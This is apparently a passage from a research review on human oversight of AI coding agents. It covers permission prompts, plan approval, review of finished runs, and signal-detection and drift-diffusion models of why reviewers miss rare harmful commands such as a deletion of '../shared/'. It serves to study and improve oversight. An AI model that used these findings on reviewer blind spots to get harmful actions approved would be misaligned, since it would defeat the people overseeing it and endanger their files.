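| Simulated day, screened by a model | 7 of 10 | 53.9% | 11% | 12 |
| Short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8% | 16 |
| Exact details added | 6 of 12 | 56.7% | 10% | 23 |
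| Instructions and log added | 6 of 12 | 67.5% | 13% | 39 |
| Consequence stated | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14% | 33 |

The times are averages for Yan's participants and medians for Hossain and colleagues'. The difference between the last two rows could be chance.

Across experiments, what people had to read seems to matter more than how quickly they decided. Yan's participants took 8 seconds and caught more harmful actions than volunteers who took 16 seconds over a short description. "Read your private messages" states the consequence, whereas a shell command leaves the reader to work it out. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, stating the consequence instead of giving a short description raised the catch rate by 31 points, with everything else the same, but people also refused more of the acceptable requests.

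How people understood their task probably matters as much. Yan's participants were there only to make approval decisions. Their instructions told them to decide "like supervising a new assistant", and just before starting they had answered eight questions, five of them about an assistant spending, posting, deleting or reading things without being asked. That was a strong hint about what to watch for. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish coding work, and the prompt interrupted them, as it does most developers.

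The share of harmful requests differs greatly too. It was 39% in the simulated day, while each coding session had one harmful prompt, sometimes among more than fifty. People find rare things less often than common ones, and someone who has just refused a public post has a reason to read the next request. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and suggest varying the share of violations in future experiments, which nobody has yet done with agent prompts.

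Two other differences, expertise and the definition of harm, probably matter less. Anthropic's testers were software professionals and Yan's participants were not, but nothing in these studies suggests that technical people do worse by 46 points, and they should do better on shell commands. The definition of harm works against Yan's participants, since approving a $12 insurance policy counts as a miss just as approving a destructive command does. They might have blocked more than 60% of actions as bad as those in Anthropic's test, which would widen the gap.

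The lower figure is probably the better guide for a developer at work. A coding agent's requests are mostly to run shell commands, nearly all of them harmless, and they interrupt someone who wants the job done. The main reason to expect a higher rate is that the developer's own files are at risk, while participants in the three experiments had nothing at stake that they would have minded losing.

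## Whether people review whole plans better than single actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its permission prompts. Anthropic published both figures in August 2026 and presented the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That may be true, but a rejection rate only measures how often people say no, and Anthropic gave no data on why users rejected plans or whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones.

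The two rates also measure different things, since a plan covers a whole task and a prompt covers one action. If a task produces 16 prompts and the user has a 3% chance of refusing each one, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%. This calculation assumes that refusals are independent, but one bad idea from the agent can lead to several in a row. Still, people who approve action by action might object to about as many tasks as people who approve plans.

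Many rejections are probably matters of preference. A developer might reject the harmless cleanup plan because they would rather leave the settings files alone this week. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used an agent that let them edit its plan, and seven added their own preferences at that stage. Rejecting a plan also causes little disruption because nothing has run yet and the agent writes another version, whereas a no without explanation at a permission prompt usually stops the work halfway.

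Plans also come up less often than prompts, so the third plan of the day may get more attention than the fortieth prompt. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. But whether planning catches mistakes depends on what a person can find out from the plan.

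### What checking a plan involves

To check the five-step cleanup plan, the developer has to recall what the request was for. "Clean it up" might mean freeing disk space or making the project easier to work on, and removing unused packages may serve only one of those aims. The plan's text is most useful here, because the developer can compare each step with the goal. But the developer may not have settled on a goal yet, and can't check the plan against it until then. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study changed what they wanted after seeing partial results.

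The developer also has to look for missing steps. The cleanup plan includes no backup and no check on whether other projects use a folder. Nothing on the page marks either gap, so the developer has to work out what a good plan would contain and compare this one against it. Someone who has cleaned up many projects may do this in seconds, but a person who delegated the job because they didn't know how to do it may not be able to.

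Hidden assumptions are harder to catch. Step 1 of the plan, finding the folders that hold leftovers, assumes that the agent can tell leftovers from folders still in use, and a careful reader could spot that. But the agent makes other assumptions only after the user has read the plan, when it has to choose between options or can't find something it needs.

Finally, the developer has to predict side effects, although the plan doesn't yet name the folders that the agent will delete. A plan can also look safer than it is. Step 5 runs the test suite, and some developers in the interviews treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The project's tests would probably still pass after the agent deleted `../shared/`, because the projects that need the folder are elsewhere.

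### Judging a plan before it runs

Only one of these studies asked people to judge plans before the agent carried them out, and the plans' quality made little difference to their judgments. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online worked through six everyday tasks with a simulated assistant. Three of the assistant's plans were sound and three were flawed. The participants were split into four groups of about 60. One group could edit the plan, one could correct each action before it ran, one could do both, and one could do neither.

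At the planning stage, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The 127 people who couldn't edit the plans distrusted 3% to 21% of the flawed ones and 3% to 19% of the sound ones, depending on the task and the group. Averaged over the tasks, both rates were about 13%, so these people were no more suspicious of flawed plans than of sound ones.

That result overstates the failure a little, because the question was about the outcome and a flawed plan sometimes worked. He and colleagues marked down the plan for a credit card payment because it lacked a step for looking up the full card number, yet the assistant got the right result in 78% of runs with no human involvement. The clearest test is a plan that put two currency trades in one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained, so it never completed both trades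 unless someone changed the plan. About 16% of the people who saw that plan unedited distrusted it.

The same experiment comes close to a direct comparison of plan approval with per-action approval. These are the shares of runs that ended with a correct result:

| Task | Where the problem was | No review | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Two trades in one step of the plan | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
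| Credit card payment | Missing step in the plan | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | Unnecessary step in the plan | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Weekday alarms | None | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Return flights | None | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound plan, wrong itinerary chosen later | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The differences between the averages are small enough to be chance, but two tasks show why neither kind of review can replace the other. People who reviewed only the actions never fixed the currency trades, because they could correct an action but couldn't add the missing one. In the Japan trip task, the plan correctly included choosing an itinerary, but the assistant then chose one that didn't match the request. Reviewing the plan didn't help with that task, while reviewing the actions raised the success rate from 6% to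 only 23%.

People also made good plans worse. When they could edit the sound plan for the alarms, its success rate fell from about 92% to about 78%. Across all six tasks, editing slightly reduced the average quality of the plans, and people who edited them reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration. Rejecting or rewriting a plan therefore doesn't necessarily improve it, which is another reason for caution about the 39%.

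Starting from a high-quality plan didn't guarantee a good result either, as 235 of 717 such runs (33%) went wrong. In nearly all of those, the assistant filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a usable action. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. A current model would make far fewer of these mistakes, but it would still have to fill in details that the plan leaves open. None of the plans was dangerous, so the experiment measured how well people notice ordinary flaws. Participants earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result.

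### Missing errors in a finished run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people reviewing an agent's work afterwards, when they could see the plan, the agent's steps and the result. This should be easier than judging a plan alone. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before.

Participants in the first study used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that operates a web browser, to do three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 participants got this wrong. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, which two people noticed, one because the agent asked about it and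 the other because they happened to be watching. No plan could have revealed either problem, since "find the ticket prices" is a reasonable step.

The second study compared three summaries of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, and a checklist of requirements and assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each format was tested on different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly, and one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". This habit is worrying for plan approval, because reviewers can judge only the proposed process before the work starts.

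For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the checklist to the full record of the run. Twelve new people judged eight answers each, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for four. They decided correctly in 35 of 48 cases (73%) with the old display and 37 of 48 (77%) with the new one. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole gain came from wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers. They caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271.

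The new interface also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old interface. Measured in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), the effects were 0.18 for accuracy, −0.65 for the time to catch an error and 0.85 for confidence in a wrong approval. With 12 people, all three estimates are imprecise, and the new interface could have lowered accuracy somewhat or raised it a good deal.

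Reviewers did better with another format, a graph of the agent's steps. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, had 20 regular users of AI agents judge office tasks that an agent had finished, such as sorting customer reviews into a spreadsheet. In some sessions participants saw only the chat and the results. In others, they could also open the graph, which showed each step and how data passed between steps. They judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%).

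The graph's benefit depended on the kind of error. In two of the four tasks, the instructions left out a step or sent the results to the wrong places, and a plan written from them would probably have shown the fault. People caught these errors in 10 of 11 sessions with the graph and 5 of 12 without it. In the other two tasks, the agent accepted an invented place as European, or read a list of old reviews and then failed to use it. Such errors arise only while the agent works, and people caught them in 5 of 12 sessions with the graph and 2 of 11 without it.

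Every run that counted contained an error, so someone who distrusted everything would have scored perfectly, and the study can't show how often a graph leads people to reject good work. The participants' methods also seem to have mattered. Those who compared sources, for instance by checking the results against the instructions, succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who only looked over the results succeeded in 1 of 10. Participants chose their own methods, so the careful ones may have done better whichever method they used.

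### Where to place a check

Some errors arise only during execution, so a person might do better to check partway through than to spend all their attention on the plan or the result. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out where such checks should go. They first watched eight people supervise agents. The participants often checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, traced the steps from the beginning to find the error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work from that point.

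Their model puts a time on each part. If the user last checked at one step and will next check at a later one, the expected time to finish the task is

*C* + *P*₀ × *R* + Σ *P*ₘ × (*D*ₘ + *F*ₘ + *A*ₘ + *R*ₘ)

*C* is the time to confirm the latest result. *P*₀ is the chance that every step since the last check was correct, and *R* is the time the rest of the task takes in that case. *P*ₘ is the chance that step *m* was the first to go wrong. If it was, the user spends *D*ₘ finding the error and *F*ₘ explaining the correction, the agent spends *A*ₘ redoing the work, and the rest of the task takes *R*ₘ. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that the third step after a check is the first error is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, about 8%. Checking more often adds confirmations but shortens searches and reduces the work to redo. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find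 the schedule of checks with the lowest expected time.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents through shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checking at the scheduled points took 229 seconds per task on average, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds for checking only at the end, and 39 people preferred it. The scheduled checks took about 29% less time when the error came early and about 2% less when it came in the middle, but 4.5% more when it came late.

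The large time saving on early errors doesn't show that plan approval, the earliest possible check, works better, because the model assumes the starting point is correct and so leaves out the possibility that the plan itself is wrong. The model also measures only time. The experiment doesn't show whether people missed fewer errors, and six of each person's seven trials contained one, so they had good reason to look for them. An agent also can't fix a permanent deletion by redoing the step. Zhou and colleagues suggest that high-stakes actions may need a compulsory check however reliable the agent is. In the cleanup job, the natural place for one is between steps 1 and 2, when the agent has a list of folders but hasn't deleted any.

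### Length, fluency and format

People say that long records discourage them from reading. Nine of the 12 people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study found the agent's record wordy, repetitive or hard to follow. One participant in Wu, Wang and colleagues' study accepted a batch of job screenings because the spreadsheet had three rows for three CVs. But a summary can leave out the one detail that was wrong. None of these experiments compared long and short versions of the same plan, so there is no basis yet for recommending a length.

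Fluent, orderly writing probably makes a bad plan harder to doubt. He and colleagues blame the plausibility of the plans in their study, which were neatly numbered and covered most of what the task required. One participant commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". The explanation fits the results, but testing it would require showing people clumsy and polished versions of the same flawed plan.

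There is better evidence on format. A graph helps people notice missing or misdirected steps more than steps the agent carries out wrongly. Checklists can reassure people too much. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface showed a green tick beside a requirement if the agent's own record indicated it had been met, even when the record was wrong. Questions that force the reviewer to examine a plan's assumptions might work better than ticks, but none of these studies tested them.

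Nobody has yet shown the same harmful step to some people in a plan and to others in a permission prompt. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but Anthropic did not report a similar test for plans. It is also unclear whether people review plans less carefully after approving many of them.

The effect of a deadline on plan review is also unknown. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study had a timer that turned red after five minutes, but everyone had the same limit and the average decision took less than four. A test could give some reviewers 30 seconds and others several minutes to review the same mix of sound and flawed plans. Time pressure would probably do the most harm to the search for missing steps, because a reviewer who skips that search sees nothing wrong. A developer with a meeting in two minutes may also not have time to wait for a second plan,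 so the 39% rejection rate could fall sharply when people are in a hurry, regardless of the plans' quality.

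## What an approval rate shows: signal detection

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and 61% of plans. These rates depend on how often the agent proposes something harmful, how well users recognise harm, and how readily they refuse. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate these three factors. Radar researchers did much of the early work on the theory, and psychologists began applying it to human judgment in the 1950s.

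### Ability and readiness to refuse

In signal detection theory, each proposal gives the reviewer an impression of danger somewhere on a single scale. `npm test` makes a weak impression and `rm -rf ~/` a strong one, but impressions vary a lot. A long command that deletes only build leftovers can look alarming, and a harmful one can look routine. Impressions from acceptable proposals form a bell curve, and those from harmful proposals form a second bell curve centered higher on the scale. The curves overlap, so some impressions could come from either kind of proposal.

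Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of a bell curve's spread. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the reviewer can only guess. A reviewer who draws the line halfway between the peaks judges 69% of each kind of plan correctly at d′ = 1, 84% at d′ = 2 and 93% at d′ = 3.

The criterion, k, is the point on the scale above which the reviewer rejects, measured from the peak of the acceptable curve. A higher k means fewer false rejections but also fewer harmful plans caught. A reviewer can move k without becoming better or worse at recognising harm.

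Neither quantity is visible directly, but both follow from the two error rates. The simple version, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets out, assumes that the curves have the same spread:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The criterion k is −z(false rejection rate).

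In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, for instance, people shown the short description had a catch rate of 45% and a false rejection rate of 8%, which gives a d′ of about 1.3 and a k of about 1.4. When the consequence was stated, the rates were 76% and 14%, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a k of about 1.1. People told the two kinds apart better and also became readier to refuse. Greater readiness to refuse would by itself have raised the catch rate to only about 58%. These estimates are rough because they pool the answers of 20 people per screen.

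### Where the criterion should be

A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should reject a proposal when approving it has the higher expected cost. Let p be the prevalence of harm. For a given impression of danger, rejection is the better choice when

p × (chance that a harmful proposal looks like this) × (cost of a miss)

is larger than

(1 − p) × (chance that an acceptable proposal looks like this) × (cost of a false rejection).

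Dividing through, the reviewer should reject when the impression is more than β times as likely to come from a harmful proposal as from an acceptable one, where

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a miss)

For two bell curves of equal spread, that likelihood ratio at a point x on the scale is e^(d′x − d′²/2). Setting it equal to β and solving for x gives the best criterion:

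k = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

d′/2 is the midpoint between the peaks, and ln(β)/d′ is how far the reviewer should move the criterion from that midpoint. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives only ln(β)/d′ because it measures the criterion from the midpoint. The criterion should be higher when harm is rare and lower when misses do more damage. The formula here gives correct decisions a value of zero, but the version in *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias* also allows other values.

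Suppose d′ is 2, one proposal in a hundred is harmful, and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false rejection. Then β = 99/50 = 1.98, ln(β) = 0.683, and k = 1 + 0.342 = 1.342. This cutoff is 0.658 standard deviations below the harmful peak, so the reviewer catches just under 75% of harmful proposals. It is 1.342 standard deviations above the acceptable peak, so the reviewer also rejects 9% of acceptable ones.

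If the same person comes to believe that only one proposal in a thousand is harmful, β rises to 19.98, k rises to about 2.50, and the catch rate falls to 31%. If the belief stays at 1% but haste cuts d′ to 1, the catch rate falls to 43%. The table gives the weighted total of each reviewer's mistakes over 1,000 proposals, 10 of which are actually harmful, counting one false rejection as one unit.

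| Reviewer | d′ | Believed prevalence | k | Catch rate | False rejections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 1% | 1.34 | 74.5% | 9.0% | 217 |
| Thinks harm is rarer than it is | 2 | 0.1% | 2.50 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 351 |
| Hurried | 1 | 1% | 1.18 | 42.7% | 11.8% | 404 |
| Approves everything | – | – | – | 0% | 0% | 500 |

The hurried reviewer catches more harm than the one with the wrong belief but does worse overall, because haste also makes them refuse more harmless work. More time per prompt would do little to help a reviewer who still thinks there is nothing to find.

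A reviewer can reasonably come to hold that belief. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* describes the person making such choices as working from subjective estimates, not necessarily conscious, of how common the target is and what each outcome is worth. Someone who has approved 400 prompts and noticed no harm has good grounds for a low estimate of how common harmful prompts are. If 1% of prompts were harmful, the chance of 400 harmless ones in a row would be about 2%, while at 0.1% it would be 67%. But reviewers also count the misses they never discover as harmless prompts, so people who miss more will tend to think harm is rarer.

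If one plan in a thousand is harmful, the reviewer who catches 31% of the harmful plans is doing as well as anyone can with that ability and that weighting of errors. To catch 75% again, the reviewer would have to treat a miss as 500 times as bad as a false rejection. That may be about right for a deletion with no backup, since a lost day's work is nearly a thousand times as long as the half minute saved.

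### Three ways to approve 97%

Anthropic took the 97% rate as a sign of reflexive clicking, but very different reviewers can produce it. Suppose people answer 10,000 prompts and 100 of them are harmful:

| Reviewer | Harmful prompts refused | Acceptable prompts refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who reads closely (d′ = 3.7, a miss costs 50 times as much) | 95 | 207 | 97.0% |
| Hurried developer (d′ = 1, a miss costs 25 times as much) | 19 | 300 | 96.8% |
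| Someone who refuses 3% at random | 3 | 297 | 97.0% |

A false rejection is twice as bad for the hurried developer as for the expert, which is plausible if the developer has a meeting in two minutes and the agent stops when refused. The expert protects the files about 30 times as well as the person refusing at random, but their approval logs would look the same.

Separating a reviewer's ability to spot harmful proposals from their general tendency to approve requires both the miss rate and the false rejection rate. The miss rate is harder to estimate because it takes many harmful proposals. If a reviewer catches about 75% of harmful proposals, estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes roughly 72 of them. At a prevalence of 1%, finding that many means sorting through about 7,200 real approval prompts. Planting harmful test proposals avoids this search. Ordinary prompts can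 supply the false rejection rate if somebody checks whether the rejected proposals were harmful.

### Why people miss rare things

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images for targets that were only sometimes present. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in searches for letters, weapons in X-rayed bags, cancers and road hazards.

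A baggage-screening game had 78 forbidden items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 30 in 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The study itself, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014), found that detection rose roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency. Players also had less practice with the rare items, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the frequency of each particular threat seems to matter. Harmful commands come in many forms, and a developer might see any one of them only once a year.

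A shift in criterion accounts for most of the laboratory results. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion moved 1.80 standard deviations towards answering "absent", while the change in d′ was small and could have been zero. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

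Searchers can also stop looking too soon. The leading account has two thresholds, one for how much an item must look like a target and another for how long to search before giving up. Either could lead a developer to approve `rm -rf build/ tmp/ ../shared/`. The developer might read the third path and decide that it looks fine, or might stop reading after `build/`. In the second case, changing the developer's standard of danger would not help, because they never read the third path.

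There are competing explanations for the misses. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes them to how much an item must stand out before the searcher considers it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed the misses mainly to lapses of attention. Some misses may be slips of the finger. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that searchers can fall into a habit of pressing the "absent" key, and that people allowed to correct their last answer can catch such errors. A developer who has pressed the same key forty times could make the same slip, but can't always undo an approval.

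The rarity of harm alone could explain the gap between the 13.6% of harmful actions caught in Anthropic's coding sessions and the 59.6% caught in Yan's simulated day, where harm was common. Yan's participants had a d′ of about 1.8. If the share of harmful actions had fallen from 39% to 2% and they had adjusted their threshold for rejecting actions perfectly, they would have caught only about 5% of the harmful ones. This assumes that they weighed misses and false alarms as before. People probably adjust less than that, and the two tests differ in many other ways.

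### Evidence from clinics and airports

North American breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so it is a good place to look for the effect outside the laboratory. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to an urban hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test session. The images were the same, so harder cases can't explain the difference. But the radiologists in the session knew they were taking a test, which may have sharpened their attention as much as the change in prevalence did.

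The evidence from airports is weaker. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but without a comparison to searches where targets are common, such a figure can't show that the rarity of targets caused the misses.

Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect because they tend to share the same bias. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. The majority verdict of seven students was slightly worse, because voting makes an error more likely when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. Voting did reduce errors in the less extreme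 conditions. A second developer who has also seen only harmless prompts may therefore add little protection.

### Planting test items

An obvious way to make harmful plans less rare is to add fake ones. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets in 2007, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down, and only one increased the number of rare targets found. It combined short bursts in which targets were common with feedback after each answer. It also increased false alarms, which correspond to false rejections in plan review.

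Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted items work as well scattered through the task as in a single burst. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 25 of which contained a T. Adding 50 planted displays with feedback improved detection in the real ones, and it made no difference whether the planted displays came in one burst or were scattered. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition, and people took about a quarter of a second longer to answer that there was no target.

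Later experiments showed that the benefit was narrow. When people searched for either a T or an O, their detection of each letter improved in proportion to how often it had been planted, and improved little for a letter that was never planted. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at shapes that resembled the planted letter. For coding agents, this suggests that planting `rm -rf ~/` would train people to spot that command but might not help them spot `../shared/`. Planted items would have to cover a wide range of harmful commands, including ordinary-looking ones. The experiments used letters, though, and people who understand commands may generalise better.

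Feedback also matters. Becker and colleagues found that people without it improved only on the letter planted often, while people with it also improved a little on the letter planted less often, perhaps because they learned about the targets they had missed.

In Epping and colleagues' field experiment, 290 people on a medical labelling platform judged cell images, 20% of them cancerous. A third of the images came with the correct answer afterwards. When 20% of those feedback images were cancerous, people missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the other images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the normal ones. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, misses fell and false alarms rose, bringing the two rates much closer together. Most of that shift looks like a lower criterion for calling a cell cancerous, rather than a better ability to tell cancerous cells from normal ones.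 Lowering the criterion is the right change where misses do far more harm than false alarms.

Some participants gave a likelihood on a slider instead of answering yes or no. Averaging nine people's answers and correcting for their shared tendency to guess low brought misses down to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. An organisation could do the same for its riskiest actions by asking several reviewers how dangerous a proposal looks, then setting the criterion itself. This would be far too slow for ordinary prompts.

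Airports in many countries already test screeners with planted threats. Software projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and screeners learn it was a test as soon as they spot it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system and screeners found the work more engaging. The performance data are classified in the United States, so outsiders can't say how much it helps. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity beyond what screeners achieved when two of them checked each image.

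Planting harmful commands to measure reviewers can lower their criterion for flagging a command, because it makes harm seem more common. A test with many planted commands will therefore overstate how well people do on an ordinary day. A test with one per session, like Anthropic's, affects behaviour less but provides little information about any one reviewer.

### Signal detection and the oversight of AI

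Researchers have begun to apply the model to people and programs that check AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats a person's monitoring of an AI system as signal detection, and lists hidden, delayed or scattered cues and too little viewing time among the things that make monitoring worse. These mostly lower d′. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI decision aids that leave people equally accurate, and finds that the aids can still shift the criterion, or how much evidence people require, even when those people are experts in the subject.

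The largest of these experiments tested AI reviewers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error, such as a place over the user's budget. The models made 4,551 usable judgments. The account accompanying each recommendation varied from nothing to a detailed list of checks supposedly carried out. The models caught at least 99% of the errors whatever the account contained, but some wrongly rejected more of the correct recommendations when the account was more detailed. The worst affected model rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the most detailed one.

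Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described removed much of the problem, and the two Anthropic models barely changed under any condition. The experiment shows how misleading a catch rate can be by itself, since 99% would look like excellent oversight. The contradicting evidence was always on the screen, so the experiment doesn't show how such reviewers handle errors they can't see. It also doesn't show that people would react the same way.

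### Where the model fits badly

Real proposals can't be ranked on a single scale of danger. A command can be risky because it deletes, leaks or spends, and a reviewer may be good at noticing one of these and poor at another. A missing backup step gives the reviewer nothing to notice. A single d′ averages over these differences and can hide them. Suppose half of all harmful proposals look obviously bad (d′ = 4) and the other half look exactly like harmless ones, as `python3 setup.py` can. A reviewer with k = 2 would catch 98% of the obvious half and 2% of the rest. The reviewer's overall error rates would then give a d′ of 2, the same as for the careful reviewer in the worked example, but extra care would not help with the half that looks harmless.

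The consequences of a mistake also vary from prompt to prompt, so a sensible reviewer needs a lower criterion for rejecting a deletion than for rejecting a file read. A tester can find out how the reviewer handles each type of action by planting enough items of each type.

A harder problem is that developers seldom get clear feedback on an approval. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more in studies where people learned after every answer whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, the criterion moved the other way as harm became rare, and people began to count milder cases as harmful. Rarity may therefore affect developers less than it affects people in laboratories, although an agent that carries on smoothly after each yes may feel like confirmation. Developers who never learn which approvals were mistakes also can't work out the prevalence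 that the formula needs, or how much harm a miss does, so anyone setting a criterion for permission prompts is for now guessing at both.

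## How less time per decision produces more errors

People make more errors when they decide faster, even if their ability stays the same. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy tradeoff. Signal detection theory does not account for it because the theory leaves out decision time. A reviewer compares an impression of danger with a criterion, whether that takes two seconds or two minutes. The drift-diffusion model explains the tradeoff by treating a decision as evidence that builds up over time. The statisticians Barnard and Wald worked out an early version in the 1940s for deciding when to stop collecting samples, and psychologists later used it to describe how quickly and accurately people choose between two answers.

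### How evidence builds up

Suppose the developer in the cleanup job is looking at `rm -rf build/ tmp/ ../shared/`. In the model, the developer keeps a running total of evidence that starts at zero. Signs of harm push the total up and signs of safety push it down. The evidence is noisy, so `tmp/` can pull the total down even though the command as a whole is harmful. The developer rejects the command as soon as the total reaches +*A* and approves it as soon as the total reaches −*A*.

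The drift, *ν*, is how fast the total moves towards the right answer on average, and *σ* is the amount of noise. When harmful and acceptable proposals are equally common, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give these formulas (in slightly different notation):

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*Aν*/*σ*²))

mean decision time = (*A*/*ν*) × tanh(*Aν*/*σ*²)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so with a high boundary the mean time is close to *A*/*ν*. With *ν* = *σ* = 1 and *A* = 2, the error rate is 1/(1 + exp(4)) = 1/55.6, or 1.8%. Since tanh(2) is 0.964, the mean time is 1.93 units. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that one unit is ten seconds.

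| Boundary *A* | Error rate | Mean decision time | In seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.99 | 30 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 | 19 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 0.23 | 2 |

The reviewer has the same ability in every row, and only the amount of evidence they require before answering changes. Increasing the time per decision from 8 to 19 seconds removes about ten errors per hundred decisions, while increasing it from 19 to 30 seconds removes fewer than two.

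### What a deadline does

A developer with a meeting in two minutes can save time by lowering the boundary. Bogacz and colleagues give a formula, which Edwards published in 1965, for the boundary that minimises the combined loss from time and errors. With the numbers above, the best boundary is 2 if an error is as bad as losing about five minutes of the reviewer's time, and 0.5 if it is as bad as losing about 22 seconds. Someone who clicks after two seconds is therefore acting as if an error were as bad as losing less than half a minute.

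At the other extreme, an error that wastes an eight-hour working day would justify a boundary of about 4.3 and an average of 43 seconds per decision. That is surprisingly short, and it assumes the reviewer can gather evidence at a steady rate throughout.

People may also lower the boundary, the amount of evidence they require before deciding, to get through a queue. Bogacz and colleagues consider someone who wants as many correct answers per hour as possible. The sooner the next item appears, the lower that person's boundary should be, because an error only means waiting for another chance. This makes sense for a quiz, but a developer who answers forty approval prompts the same way ignores that a wrong approval can delete a folder.

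A strict time limit causes more errors than a lower boundary with the same average decision time. If the reviewer has to answer at time *T* with whatever evidence has arrived, the error rate is Φ(−(*ν*/*σ*)√*T*), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. At *T* = 0.76 the error rate is 19%, compared with 12% for a reviewer who takes 0.76 on average but can stop at any time, because that reviewer can settle clear cases early and spend longer on doubtful ones. A time limit for the whole session would keep this advantage, which a countdown on every prompt would remove.

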